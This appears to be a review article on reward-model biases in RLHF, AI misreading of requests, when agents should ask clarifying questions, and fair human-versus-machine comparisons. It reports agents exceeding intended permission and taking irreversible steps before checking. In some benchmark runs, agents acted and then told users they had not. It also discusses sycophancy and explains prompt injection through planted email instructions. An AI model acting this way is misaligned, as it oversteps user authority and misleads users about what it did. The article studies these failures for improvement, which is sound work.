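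Other features can grow in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the ideal case for sycophancy, meaning agreement with users when the facts don't support it, and traces it to the preference data rather than to a fault in the reward model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which summarises related mathematical work, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether the chatbot's more agreeable answers before this training also tend to score higher.

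### One set of weights for people who differ

A single reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Suppose that 54% of all votes favour an answer with a table over the same answer without one. This could mean that everybody slightly prefers tables, or that 58% of users choose the table 80% of the time while the other 42% choose it only 18% of the time. A reward model trained only on pooled votes can't distinguish these populations, and further training may push the chatbot towards tables for everyone.

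Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found that users are divided over some features of an answer. They analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and estimated both the average taste and how widely tastes vary. The average user would choose an answer with a table 54% of the time over an otherwise identical one without it, yet 42% of users prefer no table. The average user also slightly prefers emoji, but 46% of users dislike them. Users agree more about length. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time with the average user, and only 9% of users prefer shorter answers.

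Accuracy, which another language model graded from 0 to 10, mattered most overall. The average user would choose an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 in 73% of cases, but one graded 10 over one graded 7 in only 57%. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight.

The 16% partly reflects an assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. The analysis also treated every vote as independent, so some of the variation may come from grading errors or from the same person wanting different things on different occasions.

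The chatbot that best suits the average user may not be the best choice for most individuals. If each user had to stick with one of ten chatbots, 53% would be better off with one other than the average user's best. These calculations use simulated users and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence that tastes differ than of how much today's users would gain from a different chatbot.

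### What people say and what they reward

Asking people about their priorities doesn't reliably reveal the weights either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities of an answer, such as safety, creativity and factual content, mattered to them. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

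Of the measured features, length had the strongest link to the ratings, though the survey had not mentioned it. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question and held the other measured features constant, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. Relevance to the question added 3.7 points. Participants had given safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, but words of caution in an answer made almost no difference to its rating.

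That doesn't prove that people misjudge their own priorities, because words of caution are a poor measure of safety. Participants didn't perceive answers containing them as safer. Across the seven qualities, people's stated priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave to text measures like this one. But people who cared more about a quality did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Someone can know that they want an informative answer without knowing which features of a text make it seem informative to them.

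Concrete requests better predicted how people weighed concrete features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The software that searched the written feedback found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24%, but it missed many indirect requests.

A reward model also learns from choices that don't reflect preferences at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this as an "inversion problem", in which an observer has to separate what a person wants from habits, impulses, biases and circumstances. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random variation in choices but treats any systematic habit as a preference, so it assumes that people choose more rationally than they do.

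A rater who doesn't care about length might skim one pair in five and then take the longer answer. In 100 pairs, this rater would pick the longer answer 60 times, in half of the 80 pairs read carefully and all 20 that were skimmed. The reward model will learn the same 0.4-point bonus per 100 words as it would from raters who like longer answers.

Careless rating can also hide a real preference. If raters guess at random in half the pairs that test accuracy, the share who reject an error falls from 88% to 69%, and an error lowers the score by 0.8 points instead of 2. About 200 extra words would then be enough to offset that.

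### Which errors do models copy, and which do they add?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. To separate human tendencies from machine ones, they had both people and reward models choose between the versions. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

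The models largely reproduced people's preference for lists. They chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but most people also preferred that version, and the models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. In the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer had also won 65.5% of the time.

By contrast, the jargon-filled answer had won only 54.4% of such comparisons in the training data, yet the reward models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the rewritten pairs. The rate was just as high for vague answers. Most of the preference for jargon and vagueness therefore comes from the models themselves.

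Models' preference for long answers comes partly from people, who reward length, and partly from training, which makes the preference much stronger and extends it to lengths that people may dislike. Whether people's own preference is an error depends on why they choose longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. That perception may be correct when the extra words contain information, but not when they are padding.

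The order of the options influences reward models more than it influences people. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that all five reward models tested favoured some positions in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28%. The human annotators in *Cheems* showed no significant preference for position.

Reward models also penalise admissions of doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Every model scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it, although a warning is more useful to the reader. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. People may contribute a little to this, since estimates by Fradkin and colleagues imply that the average user would choose a tentatively worded answer over an otherwise identical one about 48% of the time.

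### Repairs and their limits

An obvious way to keep a reward model from favoring longer answers is to discard training pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, it worked well on the forum data, where the resulting chatbot gave shorter answers and still won 57% of comparisons against the standard version. On the raters' data, it removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the machine-written pairs, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

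Another approach adds training examples in which the answer with more of a given feature is the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to contain more jargon, vagueness or another feature, then trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and improved most for vagueness and jargon. For lists, however, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had favoured lists about as much as people did and the extra training made them favour lists too little.

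Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept the same training data but changed how much each pair of answers counted. Their original reward model was 87.6% accurate when the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and 42.4% accurate when the worse answer was. Reweighting raised the second figure by 14.2 points but lowered the first by 14.0, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. It also badly reduced accuracy on one group of safety questions, a drop the team traced to a small class of training pairs.

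Developers of some newer reward models have overcorrected for a bias towards long answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. An older model gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that bias, gave long answers lower scores, sometimes low enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

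The same team reduced several of these biases without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The method worked for length, position and expressions of doubt, with little loss of general accuracy. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing the signal for harmful agreement also removed the signal for helpful agreement.

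*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) chooses corrections separately for each new dataset. One test uses Arena votes in which style conflicts with the users' choice. Before correction, five reward models agreed with the users on 20–51% of these pairs. Correction raised the average by 18 percentage points to about 51%, a large improvement but still roughly what random guessing between two answers would achieve.

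A repair can achieve its aim and still make a chatbot worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

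The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressions of doubt add words and reward models already give them lower scores. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from brevity itself.

The usual tests can miss this kind of substitution because they score a reward model on a fixed set of answers, whereas training leads the chatbot to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can produce the same results on a fixed set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Developers have to examine what the chatbot writes after training, and measure several features at once, to tell the three apart. The team surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with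 enough evidence to make that distinction. Even a thorough check covers only the features that developers thought to measure.

Correcting the average weights also fails to account for differences between users. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, choosing among ten chatbots' answers based on the question alone beat the best single chatbot 54% of the time. Knowing the user's tastes as well raised this to 65%. Learning those tastes from 40 comparisons per user closed 58% of the gap in user satisfaction between the two methods. Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, and personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

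## Why do models misread instructions and situations?

A chatbot could know exactly how much a user cares about length, accuracy and tone, and still give a useless answer because it misunderstood the request. The wording of a request seldom makes its meaning clear by itself, because people hint, leave out what seems obvious and rely on the listener to fill the gaps. A model fills them with patterns from its training data, which works in ordinary situations but fails in unusual ones.

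### Implied meaning

A timid house guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest means "please close the window". Taken literally, the question is about the host's comfort, but the guest has little reason to want to know about that. The guest is probably cold, the window is the likely cause, the host can reach it, and a timid person would sooner hint than ask outright.

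Linguists call this kind of meaning, which the speaker conveys beyond the literal words, an implicature. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, so when the literal meaning would be pointless, they look for one that makes the remark worth making. If a parent asked a child in a T-shirt the same question on a winter morning, it would mean "put on a jacket". The meaning depends on the context, and people rarely write down how they inferred it, so training text contains few examples of the reasoning.

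The window example comes from *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a test that keeps a question fixed and varies the situation around it. Each item has five possible meanings, each reasonable in some situation. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%. Of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67% and GPT-5 Nano did worst with 45%, while the other ten scored between 56% and 65%. Having the models explain themselves before answering made little difference to most of them.

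Arai and Ren chose the items in a way that exaggerates the gap. They kept an item only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the answer, so the average annotator had to match the consensus at least 80% of the time. They then picked the 400 partly because models and annotators disagreed on them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it treated the word "confidently" as a sign of contempt.

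Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, found the opposite tendency. They tested eight models in English and Chinese, partly on dialogue from two television comedies, and sorted the wrong answers by type. In all six comparisons, literal readings of a remark made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. For English irony, the share was 54% for models and 45% for people, and for Chinese irony it was 76% and 15%. Literal answers often repeat words from the remark, which may make models more likely to give them.

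Only ten people took the test in each language, and they made about twenty mistakes on Chinese irony, three of them literal. The models' share combines 229 mistakes, nearly all by the weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made only about three of them. So the tendency toward literal mistakes was found mainly in the Llama and Qwen models and, to a lesser extent, in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Newer models do much better on this test. The table gives scores on the English television dialogue, with built-in reasoning switched off or minimized. "Indirect remarks" break a conversational rule to hint at something.

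| | Humour | Irony | Indirect remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

In Chinese, Gemini beat native speakers on humour and irony and came within a point of them on indirect remarks. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, so the DRInQ scores in particular may understate what current models can do.

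The two tests show errors in different directions partly because they offer different wrong answers. Four of DRInQ's five options are usually non-literal, so a model that answers wrongly will mostly appear to over-read. But both kinds of error can come from misjudging how much a detail of the scene should change the meaning of the words. A model can give a detail too much weight in one case and too little in another. Cao and colleagues found that prompting models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal mistakes, but some of them became other wrong readings.

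### When is a question worth asking?

A listener who isn't sure what a speaker means can ask, though asking about a hint may be awkward because the speaker was being indirect out of politeness. Asking matters more for an agent, a model connected to tools that let it edit files, send emails or book flights. Agents often receive underspecified instructions, which leave out something the agent needs to do what the user intended. If the agent guesses instead of asking, it acts on that guess.

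Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. Acting at once costs p × L on average. If the answer would settle the matter, asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

Suppose the agent has to file a report and is 80% sure which folder the user means. Moving a misfiled report would take two minutes, and answering a question would take the user one minute. Guessing wastes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. It should ask only if its guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

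Now suppose the user says "finalize the report", which could mean saving a final version or sending it to the client. The agent is again 80% sure, this time that the user wants it sent, so only the consequences of a mistake differ from the previous case. Nobody can unsend the report, and apologizing and making corrections would take the user a working day, or 480 minutes. Guessing would lose the user 0.2 × 480 = 96 minutes on average, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure.

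A question that only half settles the matter is worth half as much, so the agent should ask it only if 0.5 × p × L exceeds c. The agent may also have an easier option than asking, such as checking what happened to last month's report, or saving a draft for the user to send, which makes L small. c includes the minute it takes to reply, and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also lists the interruption itself, the delay while the work waits for an answer, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much.

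All of this depends on a reasonably well-calibrated estimate of p. An agent that doesn't notice the gap in its instructions has in effect set p to zero, so it will never ask, however high L is.

### Gaps that agents don't notice

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a "suitable" summary of the file, and in the missing-goal version, the user names the file without saying what to produce. They ran each of five models (two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its information and carries out its actions.

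With complete instructions, the agents finished the job without breaking its rules in 76.5% of runs. The success rate fell sharply whichever part was unclear:

| Unclear part | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information in every row, but agents that asked a question got no reply, so even a sensible question usually counted as a failure. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. Success then rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 31.6% when it was ambiguous.

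A likely explanation is that an agent stops when a detail is missing but can act on a vague one. Pu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed details from instructions in different ways. Vague references such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to spot. A user who gives a vague detail may therefore get a worse result than one who leaves it out, provided that the agent can ask for it.

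Missing constraints are the hardest gap to notice, because the task looks complete without them. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time, so their success rate was zero. That score is partly unfair, since nobody had told them the rules, but the situation is common because people forget to mention limits that seem obvious to them. Answering the agents' questions would have raised success to only about 3%, because the agents rarely asked what they were allowed to do. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

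How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness, not only the model. In one harness, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, compared with about 9–11% in the other three. Being good at a task doesn't help a model much when the instructions are incomplete. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions and worst, on average, with incomplete ones.

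### Acting before checking

An agent may also notice a problem and carry on. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should do the job in one version and refuse or ask in the other, for example because a detail is missing, two requirements conflict or a tool has failed. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting or always refusing earns zero, and guessing at random earns at most 25%.

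Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the seventeen models, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back in 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. One category covers ambiguous actions, where an instruction such as "finalize" above could reasonably mean two different operations. Scores in this category ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 53% for GLM-5.

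By the calculation above, an agent should be more careful when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a wrong report, but the models weren't. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only called for information, and they refused about equally often in both. So the problem lies partly in L, because the agents acted as if an error in a bank transfer were no worse than an error in a summary.

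The order of the steps also matters. If a user asks to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, a careful agent would first check that such a seat exists, which takes almost no effort. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already shown the agent the warning sign. In a further 2.6% of all runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then told the user that it hadn't, which would leave the user with no reason to check.

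Newer models aren't consistently better at holding back. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at it by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back more reliably than it acted (79.0% against 76.5%). Liu and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so we don't know how many a hurried human assistant would get wrong.

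### How much a question recovers

Pu and colleagues tested how much asking questions helps an agent when its instructions are incomplete. They removed one or two details from tasks that involve many online tools. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing details. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% without the missing details and 78% when it could ask about them, so asking recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost.

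The size of the fall reflects how the team chose the tasks, since half of the altered versions were ones that agents had always failed in trials. The recovery is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. The recovery also varied with what was missing. When the team removed background knowledge, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of tasks without help and gained nothing from asking. When the team removed a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range, it solved 37% alone and 78% with questions. This test was more favourable to agents than AM-Bench, where they often had no sign that a rule existed.

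Models differed widely in how readily they asked questions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and gained 32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points while asking in 73%, and each of its questions added more than twice as many points. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and gained 21. But frequent questions helped in a set of programming repairs. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts there and rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

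Needless questions also cause problems. A language model reviewed the attempts that contained questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash had asked too little in 31%. In programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that surplus questions waste the user's effort and can bring irrelevant material into the conversation, which cancels out whatever they add. Some agents also need several turns to learn what one good question would have settled. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found that coding agents averaged between about 1.5 and 2.4 turns to recover a missing technical detail.

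Models can adjust how often they ask questions when told how much an interruption would bother the user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. It also completed less of the work for the executive. Questions raised its average score for partial progress by about 17 points with the executive and about 26 with the waiting user. This roughly matches the rule, under which a higher c should lead to fewer questions and more mistakes.

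### Doubt that doesn't lead to useful questions

Models have more trouble learning from experience which of their guesses are unreliable. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a block-building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, "stack three blocks" just after a step with blue ones suggests that the new blocks should also be blue. One speaker, Pia, leaves out a detail only when the natural inference is right. The other, Lisa, leaves out details just as often, but the natural inference is wrong in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. The builder sees the intended structure after each round, so it can learn whom to trust.

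In one version of the game, the builder rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after every structure. GPT-5.1's average rating on incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 lower. People's confidence differed most between complete and incomplete instructions when Lisa was speaking. None of the models became less sure of Lisa's complete instructions, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified her omissions as the problem.

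In another version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, while a wrong one lost 10 and a question lost 5. If p is the chance that a guess is wrong, guessing earns 10 − 20p points on average. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so the builder should ask if p is above 25%. With Pia, p is zero, so a question only loses 5 points. With Lisa, p is two thirds, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average, while asking earns 5. A builder who knew both speakers would ask Pia nothing and Lisa twelve questions, for a total of 340 points over the 40 rounds.

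| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

The last column follows from the other figures. GPT-5.1's ratings showed the clearest doubt about Lisa, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about almost every gap, whoever was speaking. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but did worse overall because it lost so many points on questions to Pia. When asked afterwards to compare the speakers, the models recognized that Pia was easier to follow but wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out more.

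People who played the confidence version could also type questions, although they got no answers and gained nothing by asking. Half of them asked at least one. That half asked in 37.1% of rounds with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, so they distinguished between the speakers, but not sharply. People were also far from the ideal of asking one speaker twelve questions and the other none, though the comparison with models is loose because people faced no penalty for asking.

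In ordinary question answering, too, models can notice ambiguity without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered it when given only the question. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, since the documents usually contained an answer to one of the possible readings.

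Training probably contributes to this. Li, Wu and Chang argue that standard programming tests reward guessing, because they score only the finished code. Reward models also encourage guessing when they give lower scores to expressions of doubt. Prompting alone doesn't reliably stop it. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A small model trained this way beat the strongest competing method on three tests.

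Asking clarifying questions often and asking them at the right time are separate skills, so developers need to measure both. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods compared in the paper asked about as often but judged the need for a question quite differently.

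### Answering the familiar version

Sometimes a model responds to a different instruction from the one it was given, even when that instruction is complete. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If a user changes the puzzle so that the farmer has only the goat, one crossing is enough. A model may still give the seven-step solution, including a wolf and a cabbage that the user didn't mention.

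The cause resembles the shortcut that made models give a four-eared rabbit two ears. In training text, the standard answer nearly always follows the standard puzzle, and the few altered words have to outweigh that pattern. People can make the same kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

In everyday work, the risk is greatest when a request differs slightly from a routine one. A manager who asks for a list of customers who did not renew may get the list of those who did, because that is the more common request. The ask-or-act rule doesn't help here, because the instruction is clear and nothing prompts the model to ask about it.

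### Text that only looks like an instruction

An agent asked to summarise a supplier's email may find a sentence in it such as "reply with your company's bank details". The user wants the agent to report this request. An agent that sends the details instead has misread the context, like the car that responded to an officer's wave meant for the cross traffic.

Agents are prone to following commands in an email because the email and the user's request reach the model as parts of one long text. Labels usually show where each part came from, but the model treats the parts differently only because it learned to from examples. Nothing in the way it processes text prevents a command in the email from influencing its next step as the user's words do. Training a model to follow instructions can also make it respond to any sentence phrased as an instruction.

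Attackers exploit this with a technique called prompt injection. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which the planted instructions arrived through outside content, tool output, an agent's stored memory or its reusable workflows. The mistake can also happen without an attacker. For example, an agent asked only to proofread a template might delete a section because the template contains the note "delete this section before sending", which its author meant for a colleague.

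A rule against obeying anything in a document would not work, because users often say things like "follow the steps in the attached guide". The agent has to work out which text the user has given authority to, and how far that authority extends. If the guide explains how to install a program, the agent can reasonably follow an instruction to create a folder, but not one to email the user's passwords to a stranger. Developers can limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement by having separate software hold every payment or outgoing message until the user approves it. But each approval interrupts the user, and users who have to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

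## How can machine and human error rates be compared fairly?

The short viewing time in LAION-C probably lowered people's scores, while DRInQ raised them by choosing questions on which most people already agreed. A fair comparison needs the same cases, information, time and definition of an error for machines and people, as well as a clearly named group of people and enough data about them.

Many test developers don't measure human performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers included a human baseline (people's measured performance on the same task) and 305 did not. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests with questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

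### The same cases

Suppose a company's chatbot answers 800 simple enquiries and gets 2% of them wrong. It passes 200 complicated ones to the staff, who get 10% wrong. The chatbot's error rate is a fifth of the staff's, but its enquiries were easier. If the company tested both on a sample of each kind, it might find that the staff get 1% of simple enquiries and 10% of complicated ones wrong, while the chatbot gets 2% and 30% wrong. The staff would then be more accurate on both kinds, even though their overall error rate was higher when the work was divided by difficulty.

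### The same information and time

Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions matter. They took 960 questions from ten picture tests and reduced each to two possible answers. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after seeing the picture or both before and after. A further group answered 192 of the questions with all the original answer choices, usually about four.

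| Viewing condition | 960 questions, two answers | 192 questions, two answers | Same 192, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse, question afterwards | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Glimpse, question first | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

On the same questions, thirteen of the twenty models tested beat people who only had a glimpse, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Kang and colleagues recommend the latter condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take these tests.

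Even that condition lowered people's scores on some questions. On V\*, a test about small details in large pictures, people scored 60.6%, whereas V\*'s developers had reported 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats, but the display probably matters too. The pictures were at most 17 centimetres wide and people couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to let people zoom or state that the screen limited their score.

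A test can also give people more help than they would get at work. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In one well-known experiment, members of the public did about as well as a commercial risk-scoring program, but they learned after every prediction whether it had been right. People in later experiments without this feedback did considerably worse. Participants in all these experiments also worked from short, tidy summaries, whereas a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, statements and the defendant's manner in court.

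### The same definition of an error

In the table above, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points when the original answer choices were restored. Most of that fall happened because blind guesses are less likely to be right when there are more choices. Suppose people either know the answer or guess blindly. With two choices, a score of 73.6% means they knew about 47% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly. With four choices, a score of 57.8% means they knew about 44%. Someone who compared a model's score on four choices with people's score on two would find a large difference in ability where there might be none.

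Records from real life can differ in the same way. For example, human drivers often don't report minor car crashes. Comparisons are also difficult because whether a decision counts as an error can depend on what the person meant to achieve. Jailing a low-risk defendant is a mistake if the judge's only aim is to prevent missed court dates, but perhaps not if the aim is to protect a particular witness.

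### Which people, and how many?

"Human level" could refer to an average person, a professional, the best expert, or a professional whose work goes through the usual checks. Suppose an ordinary bilingual person makes ten errors per page when translating a contract, a professional translator makes two, and the best translator in the country makes 0.5. If a second professional checks the translation and catches 80% of the errors, the first professional's two errors fall to 0.4. A program that makes one error per page is then better than a professional working alone but worse than the checked translation a client buys. The program's work could go through the same check, but the checker might catch a different share of its errors.

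Which people a machine should be compared with depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is about general abilities, so it proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. In *HUME* (2025), a test of sorting and comparing texts, the people were the paper's co-authors. They scored 81.2%, while the best language model scored 76.1%. Co-authors may take more care than typical paid annotators, so that gap might not hold for other people.

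Small samples make scores uncertain. If someone gets 90 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A machine that scores 94% on a similar set isn't clearly better. Asking that person more questions narrows the range, but measuring how much people differ requires testing more people.

Rare errors take far more data to measure. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 300 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of 1%. To show that a person or machine errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

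For a fair comparison, the answers counted as human must also come from people. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites evidence that many workers on online platforms use language models to do their tasks, so a "human" score collected there may partly reflect a model's performance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how much time they had. It also asks developers who give no human baseline to explain why. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a sound human baseline is necessary but not sufficient, because researchers may have tested an old model, a cheaper version or a poor set-up. The twenty models in HumanVQA, for instance, included GPT-6 Luna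 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

### Test questions chosen for their results

A test made only of questions that a model got wrong can make the model look worse than an equally accurate person. Suppose a model and a person each get 10% of 1,000 questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher who wants a hard test keeps only the 100 questions that the model got wrong, the model has scored 0% on them and the person about 90%. The model would score about 90% on a second attempt if its mistakes were random slips. If they were fixed weaknesses, it would fail again, but the score would still exaggerate how often it fails on ordinary questions.

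Selecting questions that people get right has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of solving any question, and a researcher keeps the questions that at least three of four people solved. All four solve a question 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and exactly three solve it another 41% of the time (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2). On the questions that remain, the four people average 87.5%, but a fifth person would still score 80% on average.

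*Humanity's First Exam* kept a question only if at least one model in a panel failed it in at least one of four attempts and at least three of four people solved the original version. People's accuracy was 80.3% on the candidate questions and 90.8% on those that passed this selection and a further quality check. The second figure comes from the same answers the team used to select the questions, so new participants would probably score lower.

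GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless averaged 97.8% on the finished test. Selection that favours people can't explain the model's lead, so this is better evidence than an equally large human lead would be. The comparison is less exact because people answered only one of the four versions of each question, and because the team used models' answers to help find faulty questions to remove.

### When nobody sees the outcome

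Many real decisions determine whether anyone ever learns the right answer, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can later see whether the defendant appears in court or is arrested again, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody finds out what would have happened after release.

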